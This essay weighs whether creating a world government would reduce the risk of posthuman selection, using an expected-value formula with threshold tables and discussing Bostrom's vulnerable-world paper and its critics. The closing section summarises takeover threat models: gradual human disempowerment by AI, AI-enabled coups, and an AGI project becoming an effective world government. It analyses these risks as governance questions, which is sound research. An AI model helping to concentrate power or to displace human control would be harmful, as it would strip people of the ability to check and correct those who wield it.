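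One reader of *Singleton* doubted that a world government would make anyone safer. It would have all the internal problems of existing governments, which mismanage even earthquakes along known fault lines, and wars between states might become civil wars. A reply pointed out that many countries look after their forests fairly well, while overfishing has devastated the seas, which no single government controls. Another commenter thought this difference had more to do with the nature of trees and fish than with the lack of a single government. A government can give one company a plot of forest and hold it responsible for the trees, but at sea it has to enforce quotas, which is hard even in its own waters. Uploads would be more like fish if they could copy themselves and move between computers.

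One reader thought that creating a world government would take either a war or a massive propaganda effort, so promoting one was a poor way to reduce risk. Another wondered whether a non-sovereign body could do enough. The medieval Catholic Church collected tithes across Europe while European states fought one another, and a modern body might similarly watch for dangerous research and organise other countries against offenders. Such a body would carry less risk of tyranny, but it might not be able to stop members from leaving, as England left the Catholic Church in the 1530s. A levy on fitness-maximizers could not survive many such departures.

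### A simple comparison

Suppose that the future either keeps what matters, and is worth 1, or loses it, and is worth 0. Four chances then determine whether trying to create a singleton is better than leaving things alone:

- *d* is the chance that selection destroys what matters if nobody steers it;
- *c* is the chance that creating the singleton ends in catastrophe;
- *t* is the chance that the singleton, once created, turns permanently bad;
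- *e* is the chance that a good singleton steers selection successfully.

Leaving things alone is worth 1 − *d*. Trying is worth

(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *d*(1 − *e*)).

The last factor is there because even a good singleton loses everything if selection is dangerous and steering fails.

For illustration, let *c* be 10 per cent, *t* 25 per cent and *e* 80 per cent. An attempt then produces a good singleton 67.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.75), and trying is better when

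0.675(1 − 0.2*d*) > 1 − *d*, so *d* > 0.325/0.865 ≈ 0.376.

Trying is therefore better only if *d* is more than about 38 per cent. If *d* is 20 per cent, leaving things alone preserves what matters 80 per cent of the time, and trying preserves it 65 per cent of the time. If *d* is 60 per cent, the figures are 40 per cent for leaving things alone and 59 per cent for trying.

Nobody has measured any of these chances, so it is worth seeing what happens when only one of them changes.

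| Change from the first example | Trying is better if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| *c* = 0 | 29% |
| *c* = 30% | 53% |
| *t* = 5% | 17% |
| *t* = 50% | 60% |
| *e* = 100% | 33% |
| *e* = 50% | 49% |
| *e* = 20% | 71% |

Even if steering works perfectly, the threshold falls only to 33 per cent, because steering does not reduce the risk of war or tyranny. If steering never works, trying is never the better choice, however dangerous selection is.

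Armstrong also warned that preferring an open world government to a secretive one, as most people would, does not make either better than no world government. The formula illustrates this. If openness reduced *t* from 25 per cent to 10, the threshold would fall from 38 per cent to about 23. Someone who puts *d* at 10 per cent should still oppose both kinds, and someone who puts it at 50 should accept even the secretive kind if no other is available. Openness changes the decision only for people whose estimate of *d* lies between the two thresholds. A commenter called Armstrong's warning overstated, since anyone who is going to promote a singleton anyway has good reason to care which kind it is. That is true, but Armstrong was asking whether to promote one at all.

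He gave a similar answer to people who would reject any world government that lacked a feature they favoured, such as American-style freedom of speech. Some existing democracies probably lack it too, and he asked whether life in them is so intolerable that human extinction would be better.

### Degrees of loss

The formula treats every bad outcome as worth nothing. If a permanent tyranny were worth half as much as a good future, the threshold in the first example would fall from 38 per cent to 25 per cent. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were as bad as a good future is good, the threshold would rise to 64 per cent.

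Selection can also do only partial damage. In Bostrom's milder outcome, eudaemonic agents survive but own a shrinking share of everything. If that future kept half of what matters, and tyranny again counted as a total loss, trying would be better only if *d* exceeded 75 per cent. So the result can depend more on how bad a person thinks the milder outcome is than on any of the changes in the table.

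An attempt might also fail without doing harm, as the American plan of 1946 did. This possibility makes trying less attractive. If half of all attempts come to nothing and another 10 per cent still end in catastrophe, the threshold rises to 45 per cent, because the danger is the same but fewer attempts produce a singleton. But a divided world faces dangers besides selection, such as nuclear war. If it has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in a way that a singleton would prevent, the threshold falls to 29 per cent.

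The four chances are also not independent. If Armstrong is right about violent transitions, a singleton that comes out of a war is more likely to turn bad than one that states agree to. The powers that make steering work may also make tyranny easier. If an authority inspected minds so closely that *e* rose to 95 per cent but *t* to 40 per cent, the threshold would be 47 per cent, and the stricter authority would be the worse choice unless selection were very dangerous.

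### Caplan's warning and Bostrom's condition

On Econlib, Caplan repeated his chapter's conclusion that people who want to unite the world against threats "should consider the possibility that unification itself is the greater threat." He thought the history of totalitarianism showed that moderation and inaction are underrated. Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, he wrote, while those that waged total war on it often starved.

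Bostrom claimed only that if selection is heading for disaster, nothing but a singleton can prevent it. Someone who accepts both this and Caplan's warning still needs an estimate of *d*. Caplan gives a reason to suspect that people overestimate such dangers, but his poverty example does not transfer well to selection. A country that left poverty alone could see whether its people were getting richer, and could change course if they weren't. Prosperity would not show that it was safe to ignore selection, because everyone may get richer while fitness-maximizers gain ground.

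Caplan also calculated that a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of seven billion people would cost $70 billion, at $10 million a life. One reader replied that the end of civilisation would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. But a permanent tyranny would spoil the same future, so counting that future makes both outcomes worse and does not change the threshold.

Lerner (2018), a law professor at Caplan's university, reached a similar conclusion in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*. He argued that the case for answering global threats with global governance rests on little more than the word "global" appearing in both phrases. He thought nation-states were more accountable to their citizens and less likely to endanger humanity than a world sovereign with modern technology and a crusading faith that it was saving mankind. Bostrom's argument rests instead on the claim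 that states which restrain fitness-maximizers fall behind the rest. Lerner's point about accountability bears on *t* but not on the size of *d*.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Much the same debate recurred after Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and so far nobody has drawn one. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely.

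One possible black ball is an easy way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb. Bostrom also imagines one closer to posthuman selection, an action that would save each person who took it some fraction of their income but would devastate civilisation if half the world did it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. In the earlier growth example, an agent that gives up leisure saves a fifth of its earnings, so appeals to restraint would be even less likely to work.

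Bostrom's general remedy combines strong global governance with policing good enough to stop almost any individual. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Software would flag suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He estimates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if each tag cost $140 per person per year.

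Bostrom gives no verdict on whether such powers would be good overall, though some readers took this for a recommendation. He says only that the hypothesis is a reason to want them, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The Next Web (2019) quoted his view that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He lists most of the old objections to a singleton, including the danger of a pernicious ideology capturing a world government and never allowing experiments with alternatives. But he does not weigh these drawbacks, partly because he considers them well known. In the formula, he argues that *d* may be high and that strong governance could make *e* high, and he leaves *c* and *t* to others.

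Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper. He thought anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new reasons against it. He also doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable, because nobody had shown him data showing that individuals or small groups could do more and more damage. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had calculated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. A reader objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. The lack of a trend is in any case weak evidence against Bostrom, since a single discovery could let individuals or small groups do far more damage.

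Hanson also worried that it might be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that call for more governance against equally extreme and unlikely ones that call for less, and this worry applies to the formula too. The thresholds in the table run from 17 to 71 per cent, and few people could defend an estimate of *d* clearly outside that range. The formula is more useful for working out what a confident person on either side must believe than for deciding what to do.

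Some critics looked for ways to reduce the danger without new powers over people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complained that the urn makes invention look like pure chance. He proposed mapping possible technologies and their dependencies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the dangerous branches in advance. A driver whose car breaks down may not know which of its thousands of parts has failed, but he doesn't need a new car, because a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together can repair it. Ćirković admits that critics may think the space of technologies is too complex to map.

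He also argued that totalitarianism produces some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, a surveillance system that became tyrannical would create some of the enemies it was supposed to catch. But a novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and the number of such people may matter little. Bostrom had already estimated that halving it might reduce the danger from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one user.

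The Effective Altruism Forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* opposes worldwide surveillance "as things stand", though with little confidence. Its concern is that surveillance would make totalitarianism more likely, including a lock-in, in which nobody could change a society's institutions any more.

### The value of waiting

The formula omits the option of waiting to learn more before deciding, which the words "as things stand" suggest. Suppose that *d* is 70 per cent if minds work efficiently when split into modules and 10 per cent if they don't, and that both are equally likely. The average is then 40 per cent, just above the first example's threshold. Trying at once preserves what matters 62 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for never trying. If people instead wait until they know whether such minds work efficiently, and try only if *d* is 70 per cent, they preserve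 what matters 74 per cent of the time.

In this example, waiting remains the best choice unless the delay reduces *e* from 80 per cent to below about 30 per cent. At the yearly growth rates used earlier, even a century's delay would do little harm, but if minds multiplied by copying, there might be no time to spare. Waiting therefore does the least harm before anyone can upload a mind, but there is also least to learn then, because nobody can yet test how well uploaded minds work in pieces. Something like Ćirković's map would help most at this stage.

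In his 2019 paper, Bostrom argues that the world might not act in time even after learning enough. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear weapons might kill them, and by his estimate countries spent more than ten trillion dollars on those weapons, yet decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. Agreements take years to negotiate, and one country may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. A danger might become obvious only shortly before it is too late to deal with it, or only afterward.

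He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance but not using it fully until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. A system that needed the permission of several independent parties to work would be safer. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project in a crisis. If so, waiting could raise *t* as well as lower *e*. In the example with modules, if a singleton built in a crisis turned bad half the time, waiting would preserve what matters about 64 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 62 per cent for trying at once.

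The equivalent of a standby system for posthuman selection might be an agency that counted uploads and recorded what they owned but taxed nobody. It would supply the information that makes waiting worthwhile, but it would also give a future tyrant a complete register of minds.

### Concentrated power and competing powers

Recent work on AI makes both dangers look more immediate. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies step by step, without a sudden seizure of power. States and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over that work, institutions that still spend heavily on people may lose out to those that don't. This resembles Bostrom's selection among powers but requires no uploads, which is a reason to expect the problem sooner than he did.

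In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that check. Losing it would make concentrated power more dangerous in separate countries as well as under a world government.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how a singleton might arise without anyone deciding to create one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work. The first project to build it might become so powerful that it was effectively a world government. If the project belonged to a company, its chief executive might outwit the board and become a dictator. Otherwise its largest shareholders, probably a small fraction of society, would hold the power. Forethought prefers democratic control, and expects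 that a government would take over a private project anyway, but hastily and without involving other countries.

On this view, a singleton could emerge even if people decide not to create one. Suppose that, without a planned attempt, there is a 40 per cent chance of an unplanned takeover. Suppose also that half of these takeovers would turn permanently bad, and the other half would steer selection as well as a planned singleton would. If a planned attempt would forestall such a takeover, the threshold for *d* falls from 38 per cent to about 25 per cent. But governments could also respond by preventing any project from getting far enough ahead to rule the world, which would leave more time to find out how dangerous selection is.
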